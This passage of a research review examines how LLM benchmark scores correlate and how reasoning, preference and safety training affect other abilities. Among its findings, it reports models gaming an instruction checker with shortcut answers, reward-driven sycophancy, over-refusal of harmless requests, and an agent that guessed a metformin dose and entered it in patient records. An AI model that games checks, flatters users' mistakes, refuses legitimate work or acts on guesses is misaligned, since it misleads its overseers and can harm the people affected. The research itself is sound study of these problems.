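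Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a more dominant first component in a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, whose operator runs every test with the same software. The main dataset covers 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The others cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long texts, and instruction following. The main results use the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark. The first component explained 79.4% of the total variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. Zhu still fitted three factors, because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by construction. The first of the three explained 74.5% of the common variance.

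The other two factors still carried some information. Zhu predicted scores on each of the four work benchmarks from the other 11 benchmarks. The average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. The 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero, and the other eight benchmarks showed a similar average gain. However, three factors predicted scores better than the average only with linear learners, which use a weighted sum of the inputs. The average did better with tree learners, which sort models into groups by a series of thresholds. The linear learners fitted these data more closely, so their result deserves more weight, but the gain was small.

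*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a corpus of 923,158 records of AI agents' performance on 30 benchmarks, gave very different results. Krsteski and colleagues ranked the models within each benchmark and applied PCA to the ranks. The first component explained only 25.0% to 33.5% of the variance, depending on the minimum number of models required to include a benchmark, and explaining 80% took four to eight components.

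Much of the gap could come from the treatment of missing scores. Zhu left out every configuration with a missing score, whereas Krsteski and colleagues kept models with as few as two results and filled each gap with the benchmark's average rank. That average is the same for every model, so filling gaps with it weakens the correlations. In the example of 12 benchmarks with correlations of 0.79, deleting 60% of the scores at random and replacing them with averages would lower the correlations to about 0.32 and the first component's share from 81% to 37%. Using ranks is a less likely cause, because switching to ranks raised the first factor's share in Zhu's data.

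The batteries themselves may also differ. Messier's benchmarks range from legal work to web browsing, and its results come from many sources that used different software to let the models act. When Krsteski and colleagues estimated one ability for each of five groups of benchmarks, the first component's share rose to 54.8%. They also produced a general ranking of models from the corpus, which had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's ranking across the 74 models that appeared in both. The overall order of models can therefore be fairly stable even when the first component is small.

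The share of variance that one factor explains can change when the same scores are transformed. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted five factors to models' scores on 19 tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. With the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. After a transformation that straightens the S-shaped relationship between capability and score, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. A similar transformation raised the first factor's share in Zhu's data, so the effect of transforming scores depends on the dataset.

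*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. It compared several possible structures by how well each predicted held-out answers, measured as the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance was 0.90 for a general factor alone and 0.95 for a general factor plus a separate one for each benchmark. Here too, a single number captured most, but not all, of the predictable pattern.

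### Differences between models and the effect of an update

Even if a single general score explained 80% of the differences between models, benchmark scores might not rise and fall together when one model is updated. The models in these tables were released over several years, and newer ones tend to have better data and training. They therefore do better on almost everything, which alone produces high correlations between benchmarks.

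Suppose each model's scores on two measures are $T+u$ and $T-u$. $T$ stands for general progress up to the model's release, and $u$ for how far its developer favoured the first measure over the second. If $T$ and $u$ are unrelated, with standard deviations of 10 points and 3 points, the correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{10^2-3^2}{10^2+3^2}=0.83$$

The first component would then account for 92% of the variance. But an update that changed only $u$ would raise one score by exactly as much as it lowered the other, leaving the average unchanged.

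Release dates affect the real figures. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks with results from a wide range of dates tend to show higher correlations. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor ($R^2=0.505$). When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. In Kearns's data, adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

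A substantial general factor therefore seems to remain among models of similar age or size. This supports using a single score to choose between current models, but it is weaker evidence about updates. Models released in the same month can still differ in their base model, training data and developer, and the covariance argument depends on which qualities occur together in one model's answers rather than on correlations between scores across models.

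Epoch AI sets out two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on many tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would be much the same in both worlds, but an update aimed at one ability would improve the others only in the deep world. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Hardy and colleagues report that post-training practices can affect some benchmarks in opposite directions.

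### Preference, diversity and safety

A general factor can summarise only the measures used to calculate it. Epoch AI leaves out Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Zhu's 12 benchmarks include no tests of safety or output diversity.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how measures of preference and safety relate to general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the first principal component of the models' results on 12 benchmarks, which explained 70.8% of the variance. They then correlated this score with other measures, each oriented so that higher meant safer or better.

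| Measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS: recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench: an LLM judge's ratings of conversations | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena: votes by the public | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval: treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
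| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the two preference measures behaved much like additional capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks also correlated strongly with capability. The title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks in the last three rows.

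These were models from 2024 or earlier, but newer work also finds that the relationship depends on the kind of safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings from public votes. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for analysis. Model rankings on knowledge and reasoning tests agreed about as well as rankings on tests of the same ability. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they had the same stated aim. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. The main findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't depend on comparing old models with new ones.

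Correlations from a handful of models can mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents and found a correlation of −0.64 between avoiding harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour across their first seven models, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

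The larger sample still gave no single safety ranking. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge, where models judge whether records of agents' actions are safe, it labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe, the most of any model.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

The scoring formula also affects how closely safety on R-Judge appears to be tied to general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Always answering "unsafe" earns an F1 of 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records that a model recognised, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation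 of only 0.16.

This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced relevant benchmarks. Only 53.4% of these papers offered evidence of construct validity, and that figure counts any evidence, convincing or not, such as an argument that the tasks were realistic. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample that they assessed twice.

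Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, although recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. In a typical question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must decide which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "the man" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

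They also tested whether the way a benchmark is scored affects which models do well, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Each benchmark was either multiple choice, free response with an exact answer, or free response scored by an LLM judge. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. When they separated benchmarks only by whether an LLM judge scored them, format mattered even more and a shared subject no longer increased agreement. Some of what looks like general capability may therefore be skill at a particular kind of test.

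## Training experiments: reasoning gains, instruction following and trustworthiness

Researchers can see the effect of an update directly by training a base model for reasoning and measuring its other abilities before and after. Fu, Gu and colleagues did this in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), using MathIF, a benchmark of 420 maths problems, each with one to three constraints on the answer. The problems range from grade-school questions to the AIME, an American high-school competition. A program checks the constraints, which resemble IFEval's. Compliance below means the share of answers that meet every constraint, whether or not the maths is right.

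### What maths training did to compliance

Fu and colleagues started from four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, apparently raw base models. For SFT, they used 18,000 correct solutions with long written-out reasoning from a stronger model, QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning (RL), they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. One variant added a format reward of 0.1 for using the special tokens that separate reasoning from the answer. Each table cell gives compliance, then average accuracy on maths benchmarks, both in percent.

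| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 1.2 | 16.0 / 13.6 | 9.3 / 18.9 | 9.8 / 20.7 |
| SFT | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 8.1 / 29.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.9 / 12.5 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.6 / 40.7 |
| RL only | 9.5 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 28.4 | 8.3 / 24.9 | 7.9 / 32.6 |
| RL with format reward | 11.0 / 11.2 | 14.5 / 24.8 | 7.6 / 24.0 | 7.9 / 32.7 |

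SFT followed by RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's maths accuracy from 13.59% to 32.82%, while its compliance fell from 15.95% to 7.62%, or from 67 to 32 of 420 answers. The standard errors of the two compliance scores are about 1.8 and 1.3 points. The drop of 8.3 points is nearly four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be noise.

For the other three models, no drop exceeds 2.2 points, or nine answers, which is about one standard error of the difference. Fu and colleagues call the decline slight but consistent, and 15 of the 16 trained models did score below their base model. But the four trained versions of each model are compared with the same baseline score, so a baseline that was high by chance would make all four look worse.

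These scores may also be close to a floor, roughly what a model would score if it ignored the constraints altogether, since an answer can meet some constraints, such as a generous word limit, by accident. All eight models trained with SFT ended between 7.1% and 8.6%, wherever they had started. Three of the base models already scored low before training, so their scores could not fall much.

For Qwen2.5-7B, almost all of the drop in compliance came from SFT. The RL that followed added nearly ten points of maths accuracy and barely changed compliance. RL without SFT reduced compliance less. When the format reward was added, compliance was not clearly below its starting point, but maths accuracy was 3.6 points lower than with plain RL. Imitating long solutions therefore seems to have hurt compliance more than rewarding correct answers did. With the format reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B beat its base model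 on both maths accuracy and compliance, but the compliance gain was only four answers, and the reward did not help the two Qwen2.5-Math models.

Fu and colleagues also tested 23 existing reasoning models. Those that followed instructions better also tended to reason better, even though the two goals had conflicted in the training of Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompts left out the constraints, the six models with compliance above 40% solved 68% to 73% of the problems, while the nine with compliance below 20% solved at most 66%.

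### Longer reasoning and reminders

Long reasoning might reduce compliance with instructions by putting more text between the instruction and the final answer. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model further with RL under different length limits, giving no reward to answers that exceeded the limit. Compliance was 19.0% and maths accuracy 28.7% with a limit of 1,000 tokens, compared with 14.3% and 39.8% with a limit of 8,000. The gap in compliance is just under two standard errors, so it is at most weak evidence that length affects compliance. The 4,000-token limit gave the best maths accuracy, 40.0%, up from 36.1% before the extra training, while compliance barely changed, from 17.1% to 16.9%.

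They also tried a reminder that needs no training. When a model was about to finish reasoning, they added the word "Wait" and repeated the constraint. Compliance for Qwen3-32B rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model could follow many constraints that it normally broke, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, another reasoning model, gained less than one percentage point in the share of individual constraints met, and its share of correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Adding "Wait" also prolongs the reasoning, so the repeated constraint may not be the only cause of the lost accuracy.

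### Training for one goal and then the other

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B for either maths or instruction following, then switched to the other goal. They sampled 32 answers per prompt and recorded pass@1 and pass@32, which they call best@32.

Maths training alone raised pass@1 on IFEval by 6.5 points for the Qwen3 model and 7.9 for the Qwen2.5 model, but it lowered best@32 by 9.8 and 11.4 points. Results on IFBench moved in the same directions by smaller amounts. After training, a prompt was more likely to have 32 passing answers or none at all. Whether maths training helped instruction following therefore depends on whether the user takes one answer or can choose among many. (A later section covers the loss of variety more generally.)

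Wei and colleagues also compared separately trained versions of the Qwen3 model on 290 MathIF prompts, with 16 answers to each.

| | Correct | Meets all constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| After maths RLVR | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| After instruction RLVR | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |

RLVR on maths left compliance roughly unchanged, which is consistent with the Qwen2.5-7B results, where SFT caused most of the drop in compliance. RLVR on instruction following raised both compliance and correctness, although the gain in correctness was only 1.8 points and came from a single training run.

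Wei and colleagues emphasise that gains on one goal only partly increase the share of answers that achieve both. Arithmetic mostly explains this. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, the share of answers with both would be the product of the separate shares, which is 9.0%, 11.9% and 16.2% for the three rows. The measured figures are close to these, which suggests a covariance near zero. Under the formula given earlier, a maths reward should leave compliance unchanged when the covariance is near zero. This is only a rough check, because the formula applies to each prompt separately and these figures pool all the prompts.

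The order of training also mattered. Instruction training taught the models to begin their maths responses with the word "Answer" instead of a derivation. The base models had given that opening token an average probability of 1.9% or less. The share of a fixed set of maths problems that the Qwen3 model never solved in repeated sampling rose from 20.3% to 64.1%.

In the 20 steps after training switched to the maths reward, the share of problems never solved fell from 65.6% to 50.8% (the starting figure comes from a fresh set of samples), and the share always solved reached 47.7%. The share with a mixture of right and wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 1.6%. GRPO learns only from such mixtures, so almost no problems in this set could guide further improvement. The ability itself had not disappeared, however. When Wei and colleagues forced the instruction-trained models to begin with a step-by-step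 opening, best@32 rose for both models on two maths tests.

The instruction-following scores also overstated what the models had learned. An LLM judge assessed whether answers had real content, and an audit classified 73.5% of the passing answers from the final instruction-trained model as shortcuts, such as very short texts or strings of placeholders. The checker had rewarded these because it tested only whether answers met the constraints.

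When maths training came first, the later instruction training improved instruction following but sharply reduced maths accuracy. Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this with a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the model moves away from a fixed reference model, using coefficients of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The weaker penalties only delayed the loss of maths accuracy. The strongest preserved most of the accuracy but gave the smallest gain in instruction following, so no setting both kept the maths gains and matched the instruction-following gains achieved without a penalty.

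This is good evidence of a trade-off for one way of training, but not of an unavoidable conflict. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences may be seed noise, which a later section covers. The penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. The experiments also used one reward at a time, so they don't show whether rewarding both goals in the same run would work better.

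### Trustworthiness by training route

Reasoning training can also change behaviour that maths and format tests don't measure. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares released reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of the same family and similar size, mostly between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. It uses six measures of trustworthiness: safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgement, privacy and robustness (tested with questions about the news). The paper groups the reasoning models by training route: SFT on examples of reasoning, RL, and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger reasoning model's outputs.

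Their headline figure shows accuracy on MATH-500, a maths test, rising from 49.8% to 70.8% while all six trust scores fall. Safety, for example, drops from 80% to 20%, and ethics accuracy from 59.1% to 25.7%. But these results come from models trained by different routes. The safety result comes from distilled models, the stereotyping result from RL models and the other four trust results from SFT models. The maths result averages three 1.5B models, one from each route, and the SFT model did worse than its baseline on all three maths tests. The figure therefore largely combines the maths gains of RL and distillation with the trust losses of SFT.

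The detailed results allow a fairer comparison. The table below gives the average change from each model's baseline, in percentage points. It leaves out safety, which the study reports only for distilled models.

| Measure | SFT | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral system prompt | +18 | +22 | 0 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral system prompt | 0 | +9 | +6 |
| Accuracy on short ethics questions | −34 | −24 | −1 |
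| Refusals of the same ethics questions | +82 | +16 | +31 |
| Private data leaked after three example refusals | +51 | 0 | −23 |
| Private data leaked after three example disclosures | −8 | −15 | −47 |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | +54 | −3 | −19 |

These changes differ from those suggested by the route averages in Kini and colleagues' paper, which compares every route with one pooled baseline even though the routes cover different models. RL seems to lower ethics accuracy by 6 points against the pooled baseline, but the drop is 24 points against the models' own baselines. RL also shows the largest rise in toxicity against the models' own baselines, while SFT shows the largest rise against the pooled one.

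The averages hide large differences between models. Almost all of the rise in stereotyping comes from the 1.5B models, whose rate rose from 16% to 43% with RL and to 39% with distillation. The rates for the other RL and distilled models changed by at most one point on neutral prompts.

The study's privacy results look contradictory because its headline figure and text report results for different prompts. The figure uses prompts with three examples of refusing to disclose personal information. With these prompts, the share of answers that protect private data fell from 77.6% to 17.3% after SFT (the leak rate rose from 22.4% to 82.7%). The text describes "marginal gains" in privacy from the same training, but it refers to prompts with three examples of disclosing personal information, where the leak rate fell from 96.5% to 88.2%. Both results are correct, but the loss of protection with refusal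 examples is the larger change.

Some of the SFT losses may reflect trouble with answer formats. The 1.5B SFT model refused every short ethics question when the prompt had no examples and none when it had five, but the two larger models still refused most of them with five examples. Ethics accuracy counts only the questions a model answered, so the SFT average leaves out the 1.5B model. On news questions from 2023, all three SFT models scored 0% for exact answers. When responses that include the correct answer among other words also count, SFT lowers the 7B model's score from 14.7% to 6.2% and the 14B model's from 19.6% to 9.9%, while the 1.5B model's rises slightly. The larger models still lost a lot of accuracy by this measure, but less than under exact matching.

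The comparison also can't isolate the effect of each training method. All the SFT models come from one project, s1.1, and all the distilled models come from DeepSeek, so differences between the methods may reflect differences in data. The baselines also aren't always the models that training started from. DeepScaleR, the 1.5B model in the RL group, started from DeepSeek's distilled model of that size, which may explain why their toxicity scores are nearly identical, at 23.6 and 23.3.

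### Abilities that common benchmarks miss

Even a model that keeps its scores on familiar tests can change in ways those tests don't measure. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) used 28 benchmarks to compare seven instruction-tuned models before and after further training. This training used mixtures of general data and legal or medical material, and was not reasoning training. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its score for multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. These percentages are relative to the starting score, so a fall from 50 to 45 would count as 10%.

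SFT caused the largest changes, and they varied by model family. In the legal experiments, the Llama models' scores fell by 29.4% on multilingual tests and 16.6% on tests of consistency over several conversation turns. The Gemma models' willingness to attempt requests with missing information fell by 54.9%. Verbosity fell by 35.8% for Llama and 39.3% for Gemma, but only 3.4% for Qwen. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, since some users prefer them, but they could affect a win rate without any change in correctness.

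Under matched training conditions, the average loss was 12.7% with SFT and 2.7% with DPO. Applying DPO after SFT reversed some of the damage. For Llama, it reduced the loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. In a smaller test, GRPO's average losses were similar to DPO's, but some models lost more in areas such as following formats and using tools.

Thede and colleagues tried two general ways of limiting these changes: averaging the trained model's parameters with the original model's, and training only a small set of added parameters. Both methods reduced the unwanted changes, but they also reduced the improvement on legal tasks, much as the KL penalty preserved maths performance but weakened instruction following.

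### Correcting only the mistakes

A more selective method has produced better results. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its written reasoning, such as using only capital letters or reasoning in a particular language. The model starts to reason, and an editor (partly a program and partly GPT-5) finds the first place where it breaks the instruction and replaces a short piece of text, on average fewer than two tokens. The model continues from there, and the process repeats until the reasoning complies. Training then raises the probability of the replacement tokens, with a KL penalty to discourage changes elsewhere.

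The table compares this method with four alternatives or variants. Compliance is the share of answers on the ReasonIF benchmark whose reasoning follows the instruction. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad-level maths problems. The trained models' scores are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Compliance | Compliance with new kinds of instruction | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
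| SFT on all of the edited reasoning | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| SFT on GPT-5's answers | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO with a reward for compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits, prepared once | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits, renewed during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

Renewing the edits as the model improved raised compliance from 13% to 97%, while the maths score went from 61% to 59%. With 400 problems, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 2.4 points, so that fall is within noise, unlike the 18-point fall after SFT on GPT-5's answers. Training on the edits alone achieved more than twice the compliance of SFT on the full text of the same edited reasoning. This suggests much of the benefit comes from restricting training to the places where the model went wrong. GRPO also raised compliance substantially without a clear loss in maths, so RL for instruction following doesn't always cause the damage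 that Wei and colleagues observed.

The conflict can therefore be much smaller than the MathIF and sequential-training results suggest, at least for a large model that already reasons well. But this training preserved maths ability and wasn't designed to increase it. The maths test also left out the reasoning instructions, so it doesn't show how well the model solves olympiad problems while following them. The method that did best on the types of instruction used in training was only half as good as the prepared edits on new types.

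Yakovleva and colleagues also tested whether control over reasoning could improve the final answer. They trained the model to write a draft, check it against the user's constraint and revise it if necessary. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint, compliance rose from 85% to 96% for the types of constraint used in training. For other types, it went from 93% to 91%, which is within the margin of error. Checking was the weak point, as the model detected and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a constraint. Of those revisions, 62% succeeded.

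## Training experiments: preference tuning, factuality and safety

Training for preference or safety also has side effects, which depend partly on the method. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They started from a version already trained with SFT on ordinary instructions and trained it further on a mixture of general and safety preferences.

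- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, here with a KL penalty.
- DPO needs no reward model.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a term to the SFT loss that favours the preferred answer, so it needs no reference model.
- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs.

### The best method depends on the measure

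Factuality and conciseness below are the percentages of answers that an LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rated at least as good as a reference answer. Proactivity measures how well a model responds to a harmful request by explaining the danger or suggesting a safe alternative. Diversity is the average of three measures of how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ. Each cell gives the score on data like the training data, then the score on unfamiliar data. All answers were sampled at temperature 1. Bold marks the best of the four methods.

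| Measure | SFT only | PPO | DPO | ORPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.0 / 60.5 | 77.6 / 58.9 | 76.5 / 66.2 | 77.6 / 62.1 | **79.7 / 66.9** |
| Conciseness | 61.2 / 48.7 | **62.1 / 56.1** | 43.1 / 25.6 | 61.9 / 44.1 | 40.1 / 31.9 |
| Proactivity | 53.9 / 9.9 | 67.2 / 46.1 | **94.0 / 63.2** | 72.8 / 22.7 | 86.3 / 36.8 |
| Harmful requests answered (lower is better) | 19.5 / 58.1 | 5.2 / 17.9 | **1.5 / 11.0** | 8.5 / 41.6 | 4.0 / 28.6 |
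| Diversity (0 to 1) | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.47 / 0.52 | **0.49 / 0.56** | 0.46 / 0.50 |

Each of the four methods comes first on at least one measure, so none beats another on every measure. DPO's strengths and its main weakness probably both come from its tendency to produce long answers. The length leaves room for advice after a refusal, but it makes responses to ordinary requests less concise.

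Some of these differences are too small to matter. With 805 unfamiliar instructions, the standard error of a factuality score is about 1.7 points, so KTO's lead over DPO could easily be noise, but its eight-point lead over PPO is too large to dismiss that way. The diversity scores are also close together.

Safety results change the most when models are tested on unfamiliar data. The ORPO model looked reasonably safe on familiar data, where it answered 8.5% of harmful requests, but it answered 41.6% on unfamiliar data. On a second unfamiliar set, the PPO and DPO models answered about 2% and the ORPO model answered 45.8%. The PPO and ORPO models also beat the SFT model on every row of the table for familiar data, but neither beat it on every row for unfamiliar data.

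The study's combined safety score hides much of this. It averages three parts, two of which measure almost the same thing, harmful answers to harmful requests. The third measures wrongful refusals of ordinary instructions. Such refusals are rare, so the SFT model got a safety score of 39% on the second unfamiliar set even though it answered 91.3% of the harmful requests. Ordinary instructions are also an easy test of over-refusal, because few of them look alarming.

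Janiak and colleagues also used PPO's reward model to choose the highest-scoring of 16 answers drawn from the SFT model. On unfamiliar data, this lowered conciseness from 48.7% to 33.5%, whereas PPO raised it to 56.1%. These opposite side effects of the same reward model suggest that real PPO training can depart from the idealised formula.

The comparison covers one small model, and the methods' settings may matter as much as the methods themselves. For PPO, Janiak and colleagues tuned the KL penalty because false refusals rose steeply when the model drifted too far. The judge agreed with human annotators in 98.4% of cases on safety and 84.8% on proactivity, so the large safety differences are unlikely to be the judge's mistakes. (A later section covers judges' biases.)

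### How preference data can reward agreement

A reward model can also pick up a bias from the people who compared the answers. The covariance argument explains why a model becomes more sycophantic if its reward favours agreement, and Shapira and colleagues also explain how such a reward can arise. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model either agrees (answer $a$) or corrects the user (answer $c$). Reward models usually assume that the chance of a labeller preferring $a$ to $c$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(c))$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the difference in reward then equals the log-odds of that preference. Averaging over the base model's agreeing and correcting answers gives

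$$\mathbb{E}[r(a)]-\mathbb{E}[r(c)]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(a\succ c)}{1-P(a\succ c)}\right]$$

where $P(a\succ c)$ is the share of labellers who prefer $a$. If the right-hand side is positive, the reward favours agreement on average, and light training makes the model agree more often.

A small bias among labellers can have a large effect. Suppose 60% of them prefer the agreeing answer in every such pair. The reward gap is then $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41, and idealised training of strength $t$ multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^t$. At $t=5$, a base model that agrees half the time would agree 88% of the time. A base model that agrees 1% of the time would reach only 7%, so training is less likely to make a model agree with a false claim if it is already confident of the facts.

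The average reward can favour correction even when labellers prefer agreement in most comparisons, because log-odds give extra weight to lopsided comparisons. Suppose the base model has ten equally likely agreeing answers and one correction. If 60% of labellers prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction, but only 1% prefer the tenth, labellers prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the average reward slightly favours correction.

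Labellers might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person holds the mistaken belief.

They did test how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, picking the highest-reward answer from a growing number of samples made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT version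 used for comparison.

The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so preference training does not necessarily increase sycophancy everywhere. The overall change depends on the size of the reward gap on each prompt and on how evenly the base model's answers are split between agreeing and correcting. The agreeing and correcting answers were generated under explicit instructions, and a model's spontaneous answers might differ in other ways that affect the reward.

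A win rate is a poor way to detect this problem. If the evaluators share the labellers' bias, a model's win rate can rise because the model agrees with more of users' mistakes. Detecting the problem requires a separate test that uses questions with known answers and includes misleading suggestions from the user. A later section covers an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They prove that a suitable penalty stops agreement from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. They haven't tested whether the correction preserves the other benefits of preference tuning. It also requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when the user only hints at a belief.

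### Safety training that survived helpfulness training

Many studies have found that further training makes chatbots less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training data are harmless. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same for agents, which act through software tools. He used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the records. Its attempt scored 3 out of 3 for helpfulness but 1 for safety.

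All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tried tended to act immediately instead of gathering information first, so helpfulness training had little safe behaviour to undo. He therefore used DPO to train four of them for safety first, then for helpfulness. After safety training, Qwen asked the user for the missing dose, and this response scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

To measure how much of the safety gain survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

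$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{safety}(\text{both, safety first})-\text{safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}{\text{safety}(\text{safety only})-\text{safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

When the four models were trained for safety and then helpfulness, they kept an average of 84% of the safety-score advantage that safety training alone had over helpfulness training alone. The average was the same at both DPO strengths tested, and individual results ranged from 64% to 105%. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.2 and safety training alone gave 2.6, a model would need about 2.4 to reach 84%. In the opposite order, safety training removed nearly all of the earlier helpfulness gain, leaving an average of 11% or 4%, depending on the DPO strength.

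Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B, scored the agents' attempts. Plaut trained each agent on preferences from one model and used the other to score it on tasks left out of training. If the same model had been used for both, an agent could have raised its score by learning that evaluator's quirks, such as higher scores for cautious phrases, without acting more safely. Swapping evaluators removes this advantage when only one of them has the quirk. It doesn't help with mistakes they share, and both used the same instructions and lists of possible risks.

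The result shows that training for another goal doesn't always reduce safety, but it doesn't overturn the findings on chatbots, because refusing a harmful request is a different skill from checking a legitimate one before acting on it. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was weak, which would make the safety gains look more durable than they are.

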